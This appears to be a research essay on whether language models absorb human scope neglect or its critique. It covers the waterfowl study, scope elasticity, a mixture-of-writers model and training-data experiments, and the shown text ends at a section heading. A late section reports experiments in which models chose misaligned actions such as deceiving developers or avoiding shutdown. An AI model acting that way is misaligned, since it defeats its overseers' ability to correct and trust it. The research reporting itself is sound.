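# Do language models trained on both scope neglect and its critique learn to weigh numbers of lives?

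## Scope neglect, its critics, and what counts as a scope-sensitive model

Scope neglect, or scope insensitivity, is the tendency to value a harm or benefit with little regard to how many people or animals it affects. Psychologists and economists have studied it since the 1980s, mostly through surveys and donation experiments. Language models learn from human writing that contains both examples of scope neglect and a long argument against it. When a model advises a donor, ranks public health programmes or rates how bad a disaster is, it may therefore neglect the number affected or give it the weight that critics of scope neglect recommend.

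The best-known demonstration of scope neglect comes from Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues (1992), who gave questionnaires to 1,205 people at two shopping malls in suburban Atlanta for *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation*. The questionnaires described migrating waterfowl that die in ponds of waste oil in the southwestern United States, and a regulation that would put covers over the ponds. Depending on the version, the covers would prevent 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 deaths a year. Each person saw one version and wrote down the most they would pay. The researchers dropped protest answers, outliers and answers without a number, leaving 281 to 288 people in each group. The mean answers were $80, $78 and $88, and the median was $25 in all three groups.

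People have drawn different lessons from these figures. Exxon had hired the research team after the Exxon Valdez oil spill of 1989, when it expected government agencies to put a price on the damage by surveying the public. Desvousges and his colleagues concluded that such surveys are too inaccurate to settle what a company owes, and they left open why the answers were flat. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the economist Jack Knetsch proposed that people who answer these questions are buying moral satisfaction, a "warm glow" that a small good cause supplies as well as a large one. Paul Slovic and other psychologists point to psychic numbing, the weakening of concern per victim as the number of victims grows. Effective altruists, who try to direct money and careers to wherever they do the most good, treat the study as a warning. They think the respondents based their answers on the mental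 picture of one oil-soaked bird, and that anyone who wants to help as much as possible has to go by the count instead.

Carson (1997), in *Contingent Valuation Surveys and Tests of Insensitivity to Scope*, pointed out that the bird study's questionnaires also described the birds as "much less than 1%", "less than 1%" and "about 2%" of their population. Respondents who attended to those phrases rather than the counts saw three small fractions instead of a hundredfold difference. A few very large answers also distort the means. When Carson used data with the extreme tenth trimmed off, payments rose by about $8.50 for each additional percentage point of the population saved, a statistically significant slope. He still thought the study should probably count as evidence of insensitivity, if one accepts a quick survey in a mall. But he argued that good survey design can avoid the problem, and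 he counted more than thirty other tests on separate samples, although critics had asserted that almost none existed. Lopes and Kipperberg (2020), in *Diagnosing Insensitivity to Scope in Contingent Valuation*, likewise note that many later surveys found higher payments for larger goods. The bird study is therefore an extreme case of human scope neglect and a poor guide to its usual size.

### Two kinds of text

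Charity appeals show scope neglect clearly. In *Sympathy and callousness*, Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2006) tested two appeals from Save the Children's website on people who had just earned five dollars. One appeal had a photograph and described a girl in Mali: "Rokia is desperately poor, and faces a threat of severe hunger". The other listed facts, including "Food shortages in Malawi are affecting more than three million children". People gave an average of $2.83 after reading about Rokia and $1.17 after reading the list of facts.

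News has a similar slant. A University of Pennsylvania researcher searched 823,406 articles that major American outlets published between 1999 and 2020, and found one article for every 323 deaths from heart disease but 36 articles for every death from terrorism. Per death, terrorism received more than 11,000 times the coverage. In *The More Who Die, the Less We Care*, Bhatia, Walasek and colleagues wrote a program to find phrases such as "fifteen people died" and record the number, then ran it over 1.8 million *New York Times* articles, 5.5 million online news articles and 73 million comments from Reddit's politics and world news forums. Across more than 100,000 mentions of death, the surrounding language became less negative and less intense as the toll rose. We can't tell from word counts what a journalist felt, and editors may prefer sober language for large disasters. The reason matters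 little for a language model, because it learns to predict the words either way.

A smaller body of writing explicitly advises people to count lives. Contributors to the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists, define scope neglect as a cognitive bias that leads people to give "insufficient weight" to the size of an issue. Economists apply the same idea to demand, saying that people should pay more for more of something they want. Public health analysts compare programmes by the cost of each death averted, so a programme that averts twice as many deaths for the same money is rated twice as good. Bhatia and colleagues describe a proportional argument one might make about public policy, that saving 100 lives should attract ten times the effort of saving 10.

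The two bodies of text overlap. For example, Small and colleagues reprint the full Rokia appeal in an appendix, so the same sentences appear both in fundraising and in an argument against such appeals. Exposure to the criticism also does not guarantee better behaviour, at least in people. In the same experiments, a short lesson about the bias did not raise giving to the statistical victims.

Developers build a language model in stages. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, they train the model on a vast amount of text to predict what comes next. This produces a base model, which will continue a charity letter as a charity letter and an economics lecture as an economics lecture. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant using example answers, ratings, rewards or written principles. Many assistants also write out reasoning before they answer, which researchers call a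 chain of thought. Developers rarely publish a full list of their training text, but large web collections include news, charity pages, academic papers and forums, so a typical model will have been trained on both the appeals and the critique before post-training begins.

### Measuring sensitivity

To compare a model with a shopper in Atlanta, one needs a number that does not depend on whether the answer came in dollars, points or hours of effort. Economists use scope elasticity. Whitehead (2015), in *Plausible Responsiveness to Scope in Contingent Valuation*, proposed it as a way to judge whether people respond plausibly to the size of a good, which a test of statistical significance cannot do. Let V₁ be the value that someone puts on helping N₁ individuals, and V₂ the value of helping N₂. Then

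scope elasticity = ln(V₂/V₁) / ln(N₂/N₁)

An elasticity of 0 means that the value does not change with the number. At 1, doubling the number doubles the value. Between 0 and 1, the value grows more slowly than the number, and above 1 it grows faster. A negative elasticity means that people value the larger group less.

Respondents offered $80 to save 2,000 birds and $88 to save 200,000, so the elasticity is ln(88/80) / ln(200,000/2,000) = 0.095/4.605, or about 0.02. If offers had risen in proportion to the number of birds, respondents would have offered $8,000 to save 200,000.

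If the elasticity stays constant over a range, value follows a power law, V = k × Nᵉ, where e is the elasticity and k is a constant. Psychologists who study perception fit the same curve, which connects their work with the economists' surveys. Bhatia and colleagues cite an estimate of 0.32 for people's sensitivity to deaths in war. With that exponent, ten times the deaths produce roughly twice the response, and a hundred times the deaths produce a little over four times the response. A person with this exponent is numb by the proportional standard, but still far more responsive to the number of deaths than the shoppers were to the number of birds.

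The result depends on what the analyst counts. Carson re-examined another survey from the same dispute, in which respondents offered an average of $28.54 to protect one American wilderness area and $78.90 to protect all 57. The single area held about a tenth of the total acreage, so the elasticity is 0.44 by acreage and 0.25 by number of areas. Anyone who tests a model faces the same choice whenever a question mentions both a number of victims and their share of a population.

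Scope elasticity also depends on the formula used to calculate it. *Scope Elasticity of Willingness to pay in Discrete Choice Experiments* (Dugstad, Grimsrud and colleagues, 2021) divides each change by the midpoint between its two values instead of using logarithms. The two methods agree closely for small changes but diverge over wide ranges. The midpoint formula gives about 0.05 for the birds, and if a hundredfold rise in number produced a tenfold rise in value, it would give 0.83 where the logarithmic version gives 0.5. Experiments on models often run from one life to thousands or millions, and the logarithmic version is safer over such ranges because it treats equal ratios equally at any scale.

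### Three tests for a model

A model can show sensitivity to the number of lives in three ways. The least demanding is to agree, when asked, that more lives matter more. The next is to prefer saving more lives over fewer when nothing else differs. The most demanding is to give valuations that grow in proportion to the number of lives.

The EA Forum defines scope neglect in a single sentence, and a model that has seen it many times in training can repeat it on request. This doesn't show how the model will respond to an appeal about Rokia, a girl in Mali, when nobody has mentioned scope neglect and the surrounding text resembles fundraising. People can also state a principle without acting on it, as when they endorse equal concern for all lives and then give more to Rokia.

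Asking a model to choose between saving more people and saving fewer tests more than recall, but it shows almost nothing about how much more the model values the larger group. Suppose a model always saves five people rather than one. If its elasticity is 1, it values the five at five times the one. If its elasticity is 0.02, like that of the Atlanta shoppers, it values them at 5 to the power 0.02, or about 1.03 times the one. A consistent chooser picks the five in both cases. Carson made the corresponding point about surveys, that the standard scope test shows only whether people will pay more for more of a good, not how much more they ought to pay.

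Repeating a question does not help much. A researcher can put it to a model thousands of times, and in a sample that large even a trivial preference for the larger number will be statistically significant, so significance is weak evidence of scope sensitivity. In the bird study, one statistical model put payments at about $59 for the smallest programme and $71 for the largest. The study estimated that this gap would have become significant with samples somewhat more than twice as large, but the elasticity would still have been 0.04.

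Measuring how much more a model values saving more lives requires a scale, such as money, ratings or shares of a fixed budget. Researchers can also offer the model a choice between saving five people for certain and saving fifty with some probability, then vary the probability until the model is indifferent. A model that maximises expected value will switch to the gamble once the chance exceeds 10 percent if its valuations are proportional to the number of lives, but only above 95 percent if their elasticity is 0.02. However, a single switching point cannot distinguish neglect of numbers from a dislike of gambling with lives, because both make the model reluctant to gamble. Fitting utilities to a large set of choices is another option, but it requires its own assumptions.

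A model may also pass a harder test and fail an easier one. An assistant that declines on principle to say whether five lives outweigh one may still rate a disaster with five hundred dead as far worse than one with five. Researchers therefore have to measure a model's stated principle separately from its revealed weighting, which is the weight on numbers that they infer from its choices, ratings or allocations.

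The format of the question affects scope neglect. In separate evaluation, a person or model judges one case alone, as each shopper in Atlanta did. In joint evaluation, they judge two or more cases together. Kahneman argued in the 1980s that economists had overlooked scope neglect because they asked the same people about both the small good and the large one. Seeing 2,000 birds beside 200,000 gives people an obvious cue that the number matters. Without that comparison, they can't easily tell whether 2,000 is many. Lopes and Kipperberg list differences between joint and separate evaluation among thirteen explanations for flat responses.

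A choice between five lives and one is a joint evaluation because it presents both numbers together, so success there is weak evidence about separate judgments. The distinction also matters in practice, because a user who asks an assistant about one appeal or one policy usually supplies no second case for comparison. Researchers can get clean separate evaluations from a single model if it has no memory across conversations, since it can answer questions about 2,000 birds and 200,000 birds as though each were the only one. A person would remember the first question when answering the second.

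### Is proportionality the right standard?

Few economists would demand an elasticity of 1 from people spending their own money. Someone who would pay $80 for 2,000 birds may not have $8,000 to spend on 200,000. Lopes and Kipperberg add that the money a household can spare for the environment in the short run may be a small part of its income. Each additional unit of a good can also be worth less than the one before. In one survey they cite, people would pay $0.72 a hectare for the first five hectares of giant panda habitat, but almost nothing for an additional hectare by the time there were 200. Dugstad and colleagues note that ordinary assumptions about preferences allow elasticities arbitrarily close to zero. Respondents may also value a very large programme less because they doubt it will achieve its stated aims.

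Another defence is that any one gift is small. Five dollars buys about the same amount of food whether three million or eleven million people are hungry, so a donor who gives five dollars in either case has not obviously made a mistake. This is a good argument, and it shows that the number of people in need is different from the number an action would help. Only the number helped is clearly something the donor should respond to in proportion.

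The philosopher John Taurek went further in "Should the Numbers Count?" (1977). He imagined someone whose supply of a drug could save either one person who needs all of it or five people who each need a fifth. Taurek held that the numbers alone do not settle whom to save, because no one person suffers the sum of the five losses. He would toss a coin to give everyone an equal chance. Most philosophers who have written on the case disagree with him, but a model that adopted his position would fail the test of direction because of a considered moral view rather than by mistake.

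These reasons excuse only some of the flatness. Budgets explain why payments level off at some point, but they do not easily explain why people offered $80 for 2,000 birds and $78 for 20,000, with a median of only $25, unless the typical respondent could spare no more than that. Diminishing value makes sense for habitat, since a species needs only so much land. It is much harder to defend for human lives, because the last person saved would have lost as much by dying as the first. The argument from small gifts supports an equal gift to the larger crisis but not a smaller one, yet people often give less when they learn how many others are in need. *Compassion fade and the challenge of environmental conservation* argues that knowing about people one cannot help is no reason to withhold aid from people one can.

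Taurek's argument concerns conflicts in which saving some people means abandoning others. If a larger programme saves everyone the smaller one would save and others too, nobody loses by choosing it, so there is no need for the coin flip he proposes. His argument also can't be used to defend scope neglect in a model that answers yes when asked whether more lives matter more.

Researchers have not agreed on a minimum acceptable elasticity. Lopes and Kipperberg report proposals of 0.2 and 0.5. Dugstad and colleagues regard the lower figure as arbitrary; their own survey on renewable energy in Norway gave elasticities from 0.13 to 0.58, which they consider adequate. The panel of economists that advised the American government on such surveys in the 1990s chose a looser standard. It would reject results that were "implausibly unresponsive" to the size of the harm, and it said that nobody could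 judge this without knowing the context.

Some of the reasons that can justify a low elasticity in people do not apply to a language model. A model has no household budget unless the question assigns it one, and it gets no poorer by recommending that a government spend a hundred times as much to save a hundred times as many people. Other limits still apply, such as the response scale. A model that rates the deaths of ten people at 40 on a scale from 0 to 100 cannot rate the deaths of a thousand proportionally higher, so a low elasticity there may reflect the scale. A fair standard therefore depends on the task. An elasticity well below 1 can be reasonable for a simulated donor with five dollars, but a model that compares public programmes by the lives they save should come close to 1 or explain why it does not.

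## What theory predicts when a model learns from both kinds of text

Theories of how language models learn do not cover scope neglect, so predictions about it have to come from more general claims. Some suggest that a model will weigh numbers better than most people do, and others suggest that it will copy their neglect.

### The case for optimism

According to the optimistic argument, a model should weigh numbers of lives better than most people because its training text includes the critique of scope neglect, which most people have never read. Economists and effective altruists name the error, explain why it is one and say what to do instead, while charities that send fundraising letters about one child never argue that the other children matter less. Much of the critique appears in journals and textbooks, which developers often favour when they choose training text, and models can apply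 rules stated in that text.

Several writers defend parts of this argument, though they write about values in general. The Cosmos Institute's 2026 essay *Alignment By Default?* gives the fullest statement, arguing that values "are absorbed from the human textual record". On this view, a model that predicts moral discussion well has to represent something about the structure of moral reasoning, and post-training selects among tendencies that pretraining already produced. Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Seem as Ethical as a New York Times Advice Columnist* quotes a bolder claim that language models have "a superhuman ability to evaluate moral situations" because a person can read only so many books.

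These writers do not promise that the absorbed values will be good. Cosmos Institute says that models "inherit all of us", including the habits of people who cut corners under pressure, and it expects only partial alignment. *Alignment By Default*, an essay with nearly the same title, gives about a 10 percent chance that AI ends up aligned because a powerful enough learner picks up human values from raw data. "Human values" is also ambiguous here, since the training text records both the principles people endorse and the weightings their donations reveal.

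Some evidence suggests that models can apply what they learn in training. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) cites an experiment in which a model was trained on many statements that an assistant called Pangolin responds in German, and then answered in German when told to respond as Pangolin. But to apply the critique of scope neglect to a charity appeal, a model has to combine an idea from economics with a fundraising setting, and few authors write about both.

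In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied a simpler version of this task. They generated text from simulated experts who each knew one part of a fictional world, trained a small Llama model on it, and asked questions that required two facts from different experts. The model answered 34 percent correctly, compared with 20 percent for a shortcut based on word associations. When it wrote out the intermediate step, it answered more than 60 percent correctly. Facts about invented people differ greatly from judgments about lives, but the result suggests that a model could learn the critique and still fail to use it when it answers immediately.

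### How much of the training text is critique?

The worry begins with how much of each kind of text a model learns from. In *Organize the Web*, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers to label the pages in a cleaned web corpus of 200 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). Personal blogs made up 22.9 percent of the text, news articles 9.0 percent and academic writing 2.7 percent. In a separate classification by topic, health made up 6.5 percent, finance and business 7.5 percent, and politics 7.9 percent. *Yuan3.0 Flash* (2026), which describes a Chinese model for businesses, reports that advertisements, lifestyle news, and entertainment and sports news made up most of a sample of open web data. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) lists blogspot.com, ebay.com and fandom.com among the most frequent sites in Common Crawl, the public web archive that many developers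 draw from. The archive leaves out pages that require a login, so it misses much of social media.

Nobody appears to have counted how much of any open corpus criticises scope neglect or how much displays it. The 2.7 percent figure for academic writing is no substitute, because most papers have nothing to do with valuing lives and some of the critique appears on blogs and forums. A researcher could easily do part of the count by searching for "scope insensitivity" in an index like the one that *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) uses to trace where models' phrases come from. That index holds roughly 600 billion tokens, including biomedical papers, Wikipedia, news and Reddit comments. The search would miss every cost-effectiveness table that multiplies by the number of deaths without using the term, and no phrase identifies the texts that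 neglect numbers.

Developers also change the proportions before training. Wettig and colleagues examined a filter called FineWeb-Edu, which keeps the pages that a classifier scores as most educational. It raised the share of academic writing to 9.7 percent and cut that of personal blogs to 16.2 percent. Before filtering there were about 8.5 tokens of blog for every token of academic writing, and afterwards 1.7. Yuan's developers likewise cut advertising and low-value news, and added more text on science, finance and healthcare. Such choices favour the optimist, but they probably still leave the critique rare, since a tiny share is still small after a fivefold increase, and there is no particular reason to expect a quality filter to remove well-written news that plays down large disasters.

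### A model as a mixture of writers

The overall share of each kind of text may matter less than it seems, because a model continues the particular text in front of it. Xie and Liang (2021) proposed in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* that a model infers from the prompt what sort of document it is continuing. *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (2023) applies a similar idea to authors. Many people and organisations with different beliefs wrote the training text, and the model uses context to infer which group is likely to be writing.

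Abreu and colleagues use a weighted average to express this. With k standing for the kind of writer, it is

p(y|x) = Σₖ p(k|x) p(y|x,k)

Here x is the prompt and y is a possible continuation. The term p(y|x,k) is the probability that a writer of kind k would continue the prompt with y, and p(k|x) is the probability that this kind of writer produced the prompt. Multiplying the two for each kind of writer and adding the results gives the model's prediction.

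To use the bird study as an example, suppose there are only two kinds of writer. Both would pay $80 to save 2,000 birds. For 200,000 birds, an ordinary writer says $88, as the shoppers in Atlanta did on average, and a proportional writer says $8,000. If the prompt leads the model to put 95 percent of the weight on ordinary writers, it outputs $88 95 percent of the time and $8,000 the other 5 percent. The mean is 0.95 × 88 + 0.05 × 8,000, or about $484.

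The same model can therefore look insensitive or fairly sensitive to the number of lives, depending on how a researcher summarises its answers. The most probable answer rises only from $80 to $88, an elasticity of 0.02. The mean rises from $80 to $484, an elasticity of 0.39, which is a little above the estimate of 0.32 for people's response to deaths in war. Averaging the logarithms of the answers gives about $110 and an elasticity of 0.07. All three summaries are correct, but a study that reports only the mean may report a value that the model never gives as an answer.

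A prompt changes the weight on each kind of writer through Bayes' rule. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) write the rule in terms of odds in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*. The odds after reading some text equal the prior odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the text is from one kind of writer than from the other. In the bird example, the odds start at 19 to 1 in favour of an ordinary writer. If the question opens like a policy analysis, with a discount rate and a request for total benefits, and proportional writers are 50 times as likely to open this way, the odds become 50 to 19 in favour of a proportional writer. The table extends the calculation to other prompts, using likelihood ratios invented for illustration.

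| Style of prompt | Likelihood ratio favouring a proportional writer | Weight on proportional writers | Most probable answer | Mean answer | Elasticity of the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter about one oil-soaked bird | 0.1 | 0.5% | $88 | $129 | 0.10 |
| Plain question | 1 | 5% | $88 | $484 | 0.39 |
| Question that mentions a budget | 10 | 34% | $88 | $2,816 | 0.77 |
| Policy analysis | 50 | 72% | $8,000 | $5,821 | 0.93 |

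The mean rises steadily down the table, but the most probable answer stays at $88 until the likelihood ratio passes 19, then jumps to $8,000. Near that point, a small change of wording could turn a model that seems to ignore numbers into one that seems to multiply by them.

A real network contains no list of writers, and its answers may blend influences in ways this formula leaves out. But the formula can be tested, because it predicts that repeated answers to the same question will form two clusters, one near $88 and one near $8,000. If a model instead answers close to $484 every time, it is computing a compromise, and a mixture of these two kinds of writer does not describe it.

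### Random errors and shared ones

A model can outperform the people who wrote its training text by cancelling out their mistakes. *Transcendence* (2024) proves this for a writer whose only mistakes are random. The mistakes disappear when the model is set to favour its most probable answers, a setting known as low temperature. Abreu and colleagues describe a chess model from the same work that was trained to imitate players rated around 1000 and reached a rating of 1500.

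Abreu and colleagues tested the idea with simulated experts who each knew only 20 percent of the facts and made independent errors about the rest. A model trained on text from 100 of them answered over 80 percent of questions correctly at the lowest temperature. The experts' errors were scattered over many wrong answers, so the correct answer was usually the most common one. When the model sampled answers in proportion to their probability, its accuracy stayed near the experts' own.

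Scope neglect is a different kind of error because most people err in the same direction. Text from a million more Atlanta shoppers would only strengthen a model's prediction that the number of birds hardly affects the payment. Low temperature worsens the problem. In the example above, a model that always gives its most probable answer to the plain question outputs $88 every time and never produces the proportional answers, which had a 5 percent share.

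Even if proportional writers are a minority, their answer can be the most common one when a question is worded so that they all agree while other writers' answers vary. If the question is how many times more valuable it is to save 200,000 birds than 2,000, every proportional writer says 100, while people who neglect scope may say anything from 1 to 20. If the question asks for dollar amounts, proportional writers give different answers, because one who would pay $10 for the small programme says $1,000 for the large one and another who would pay $80 says $8,000.

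Abreu and colleagues describe a second way a model can outperform the people who wrote its training text, which works even when most people share a misconception. If experts write mainly about what they know, a model can learn to follow the expert on each subject. In their simulation, the model reached near-perfect accuracy even when each expert knew only 10 percent or 1 percent of the facts, as long as there were enough experts who mostly kept to their own subjects. This requires that the writers who are more accurate on a question also write more often in that context.

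Models plausibly meet this condition for medicine. A question about a drug dose resembles text that clinicians write, so the model gives clinicians more weight even though bloggers outnumber them. Models meet the condition only in part for scope neglect. Health economists write most of the programme appraisals, but they write few charity letters, news stories or answers to a friend who asks where to donate. People who count lives are a small minority of the writers in those settings, which are also where people neglect numbers most. Optimists have to assume that a model applies the economists' rule in kinds of text that economists rarely write.

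### What post-training could change

Developers can also use post-training, not just the prompt, to influence which kind of writer the model imitates. According to Marks and colleagues, a model learns in pretraining to simulate many characters, and post-training picks out and refines one of them, the Assistant. On this account, the same character answers whether a prompt sounds like a charity letter or a budget review. Whether that character counts lives depends on what developers reward. A character trained to reason carefully would probably count them, but one trained to be warm and agreeable might match the tone of a charity letter and respond to the one child it describes.

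*Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) provides some evidence about the direction of the change. It compared 120 pairs of models, each a base model and a post-trained model from the same provider, on how well they predicted 10,050 decisions people made in bargaining, persuasion, negotiation and repeated games. The base model predicted better in 213 of 235 valid comparisons. Post-trained models won more of the comparisons on games played only once, by 4.1 to 1, and on choices between simple lotteries, by 2.2 to 1.

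Shapira and colleagues explain both results by arguing that post-training moves a model's predictions toward what people endorse and away from what they do. This makes the predictions more accurate where behaviour follows the norm and less accurate where it does not. If they are right, a post-trained model should give more proportional answers about numbers of lives than its base model does, but should be worse at predicting what shoppers will pay. However, none of the tasks involved deaths or donations. Human raters may also judge answers about a suffering child by a norm of kindness, which does not require multiplication.

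### Preferences that nobody wrote down

Few people say that numbers of lives should not matter, so a model that learned only the principles people state would learn little scope neglect. The worry therefore depends on models learning the weightings that writers reveal without stating them. A study of life preferences suggests that models can do this.

In *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs* (2026), Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues showed people and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 pairs of stories about completed lives and asked which life they would prefer for themselves. The researchers varied details such as income, age at death and hardship at work in 28 basic stories written by a research assistant. They collected 29,748 usable choices from 2,907 Americans, weighted to resemble the adult population. They gave GPT-5.4 the same pairs and told it to answer as an adult American. It answered before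 the researchers published the human results, so it could not have read them.

Two people who saw the same pair agreed 61 percent of the time, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.22. GPT-5.4's answers correlated more strongly with those of a randomly chosen person, at 0.33 when the model answered immediately and 0.36 when it reasoned first. This is partly because people are inconsistent. When people saw a pair again weeks later, their two answers had a correlation of 0.49, while the model's repeated answers had correlations of 0.83 and 0.88. After adjusting for this noise and for real differences in taste, the researchers estimated that the model picked the life that most people prefer in 86 percent of pairs without reasoning and 92 percent with it.

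The model also came close on quantities. When it answered immediately, it valued a longer life, measured against income, about 45 percent more than people did, and avoiding hardship at work about 31 percent less. Neither difference was statistically significant. Hardly anyone writes down how much income they would give up for another year of life, yet the model roughly reproduced the rate. When it reasoned first, its valuations were further from people's, and it valued longevity at more than twice the human figure.

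Abdel Haq and colleagues warn that they cannot yet tell whether models recover people's preferences or copy their systematic biases. A model could do both in the same way. If it learns from stories and obituaries how much people care about a longer life, it could also learn from charity letters how little they respond to a larger number of victims. But it would not necessarily copy every human quirk, since the order of the two stories affected GPT-5.4's immediate answers about five times as strongly as people's, and in the opposite direction.

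The study does not show how models weigh numbers of lives. Each story concerned a single life that the respondent imagined living, so the number of people affected never changed. Ages at death ranged only from 60 to 90, a ratio of 1.5, and someone can sensibly value ten more years for themselves while ignoring a hundredfold difference in the number of victims. The choices were also joint evaluations, in which options are compared side by side, so they are weak evidence of how a model would judge each option separately. The model had been post-trained and was told to answer as an American, so its choices cannot show which stage of training produced the match or what it would recommend in its own role as an assistant.

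### Where the predictions differ

The worried side predicts that a base model's answers will follow the genre of the text it is continuing. When it continues a charity letter or a shopping-mall survey, it should be about as insensitive to the number of lives as the people who write such letters and answer such surveys. Ratings from base models can test this prediction. Optimists can accept much of the worried side's view, since a base model learns from every kind of writer. They differ in predicting that larger models will be more sensitive even when nothing in the prompt calls for analysis. Cosmos Institute expects alignment in general to deepen as larger models learn richer representations of human norms.

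The two sides disagree most about how assistants respond to a neutral prompt, such as a request to rate a disaster or suggest a donation, with no mention of bias, economics or effectiveness. The optimists expect elasticity to be close to 1 when the task has no budget or upper limit, and to remain high when the model sees only one case. The worried side expects an assistant to endorse counting lives when asked about the principle, but otherwise to give valuations much like people's. It also expects those valuations to become much more sensitive to the numbers when two cases appear side by side.

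The two views differ least in their predictions for analytic prompts. Both sides expect a model to multiply when a user asks for a cost-benefit analysis, because such a prompt leads the model to imitate writers who multiply. A high elasticity there is therefore weak evidence for optimism, while a low one would suggest that the model cannot apply the rule even when the setting calls for it. A better test is to put the same numbers into a neutral question and an analytic one and compare the elasticities. Optimists predict a small gap. The mixture example, where the most probable answers are $88 and $8,000, shows how large the gap could be if they are wrong.

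## Experiments that change the training text

To test whether training on text about a norm changes a model's behaviour, researchers can train copies of the model on different text and compare how they behave. Nobody appears to have tried this with the critique of scope neglect. The closest experiments concern other norms, including acceptance of human oversight, compassion for animals and the rules of an imaginary port.

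### Acting on a rule learned in training

A model that trains on a rule learns to predict the words of the rule, and it can do that perfectly without ever applying it. Cook, Sapora and colleagues (2025), in *Programming by Backprop*, express the difference as two losses, which are quantities that training tries to make as small as possible:

loss for learning the text of a rule = −log p(s|c)

loss for learning to apply a rule = −log p(y|c,x)

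Here c is a name or description that identifies the rule, s is the text of the rule, x is an input and y is the correct output. Suppose the rule "proportional value" is to multiply the number of lives saved by a fixed value per life. If a model recites this rule whenever it is given the name, but assigns the same value to saving 20 lives and 2,000, it has learned the text without learning to apply the rule.

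Learning a rule's text can still help a model apply the rule, because learning the text and learning to apply it adjust the same network. In Cook and colleagues' account, once a model has trained on many rules with worked examples of each, training on the text of a new rule adjusts the network much as worked examples would, so the model can apply the rule without them. They also trained a model on the text of all the rules first and then on worked examples of only some, which enabled it to apply the others too.

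The rules included artificial grammars and short computer programs that turn one whole number into another. For Qwen3-14B, a model with 14 billion parameters, training on a single program could replace training on up to 100 worked examples, and the model could apply the program without writing out its reasoning. But models learned less from rules in ordinary English than from code, and they followed a rule less reliably after training on it than when it was in the prompt.

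This partly supports the optimists. Any large model's training text includes countless rules alongside worked examples in textbooks, and counting lives requires only multiplication. Cook and colleagues also found that training on a rule could correct for a lopsided set of examples, such as web text that illustrates a cipher mostly with one setting. Charity letters are similarly lopsided because so many describe a single victim. However, the prompts in these tests always pointed to the rule, while an appeal about Rokia contains nothing that points to scope neglect.

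In *Out-of-Context Abduction*, Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025) tested whether models can make that connection themselves. They trained OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on 300 questions and answers about each of three invented chatbots, with no sample dialogue. Pangolin speaks German, Albatross gives only wrong yes-or-no answers, and Axolotl uses words that begin with vowels. They then showed the models some replies typical of one chatbot, presented as the model's own, and asked for its name. GPT-4o learned to say Pangolin after seeing German replies, but it struggled with the other two, and GPT-4o mini struggled with all three. After seeing replies typical of Axolotl, GPT-4o became less likely to give that name than before.

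Recognising that a familiar description fits a particular case is therefore harder than remembering the description. A surplus of vowels is easier to miss than replies in German. Scope neglect is even harder to notice, because a reader can't see it in a single charity letter and has to compare responses to different numbers of victims.

In another experiment, Imran and colleagues trained GPT-4o on replies in which the share of words beginning with a vowel rose step by step from about a third to over 90 percent. A copy already trained on the chatbot descriptions learned the pattern more strongly than one that had not been. The critique of scope neglect might work in the same way, with little visible effect after pretraining but helping a model learn quickly from a few later examples of counting lives.

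### Documents about well-behaved AI systems

The largest experiment of this kind changed the text from the start of pretraining. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained four models with 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens each. One model read ordinary web text, and another read the same kind of text with most discussion of AI removed. The other two read ordinary text plus synthetic documents written by other language models, with the documents making up about 1 percent of the total. One set of documents showed AI systems facing a dilemma and behaving as their developers would want, and the other showed them misbehaving. The documents took the form of news articles, research papers, lectures and science fiction, and they explained why the AI had rejected the alternative.

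The researchers then gave each model thousands of dilemmas with two possible actions, one of them misaligned, such as deceiving the model's developers or avoiding shutdown. The model trained on ordinary text chose the misaligned action 45 percent of the time. Removing discussion of AI from the training text cut this to 31 percent, and adding documents about good behaviour cut it to 9 percent. Adding documents about bad behaviour raised it to 51 percent.

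The researchers had based the plots of the synthetic documents on those questions, with nearly 3,000 documents per question, so the model had in effect been trained on the answers. But the good documents worked just as well on 1,503 questions that the researchers had held back, where the rate fell from 40 percent to 6 percent. The bad documents made no difference on these questions.

All four models then went through the same post-training. With a prompt telling the assistant to be helpful, harmless and honest, the ordinary model chose the misaligned action 34 percent of the time, and the model with good documents did so 9 percent of the time. The gap narrowed from 36 percentage points to 25, mainly because post-training improved the ordinary model.

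A small amount of text about a norm outweighed a much larger body of ordinary text, which is encouraging for the critique of scope neglect. Adding good examples also did more than removing the existing discussion, which suggests that a developer who wanted a model to count lives would not need to delete every charity letter. But 1 percent of a 15-trillion-token training set is 150 billion tokens, surely more than people have ever written about scope neglect. The synthetic documents also described AI assistants, so they gave the model direct evidence about the role it would later play, whereas the critique of scope neglect mostly describes mistakes that human donors make.

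OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports a less encouraging follow-up. OpenAI trained a model about the size of its o4-mini on 230,000 of the same documents (340 million tokens) after pretraining, a stage called midtraining. It then trained the model to reason through mathematics, coding and similar tasks, with no safety training. On the original multiple-choice questions, the version trained on good documents still did best and the version trained on bad documents worst, but the differences were smaller. In more realistic chat tests, these two versions scored about the same, and both did at least as well as a version trained on neither set. The three versions did not differ overall when they acted as agents, carrying out tasks with tools.

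One possible explanation, according to OpenAI, is that the documents merely made alignment more salient to the model, however the AI in the story behaved. If so, a defence of scope neglect might make a model more attentive to numbers, just as a critique would. Charity letters would not have this effect, since they don't discuss scope neglect. The follow-up's result may also be weaker because it used about a sixteenth as much synthetic text as the original experiment and introduced it later.

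### Moral argument and narrative

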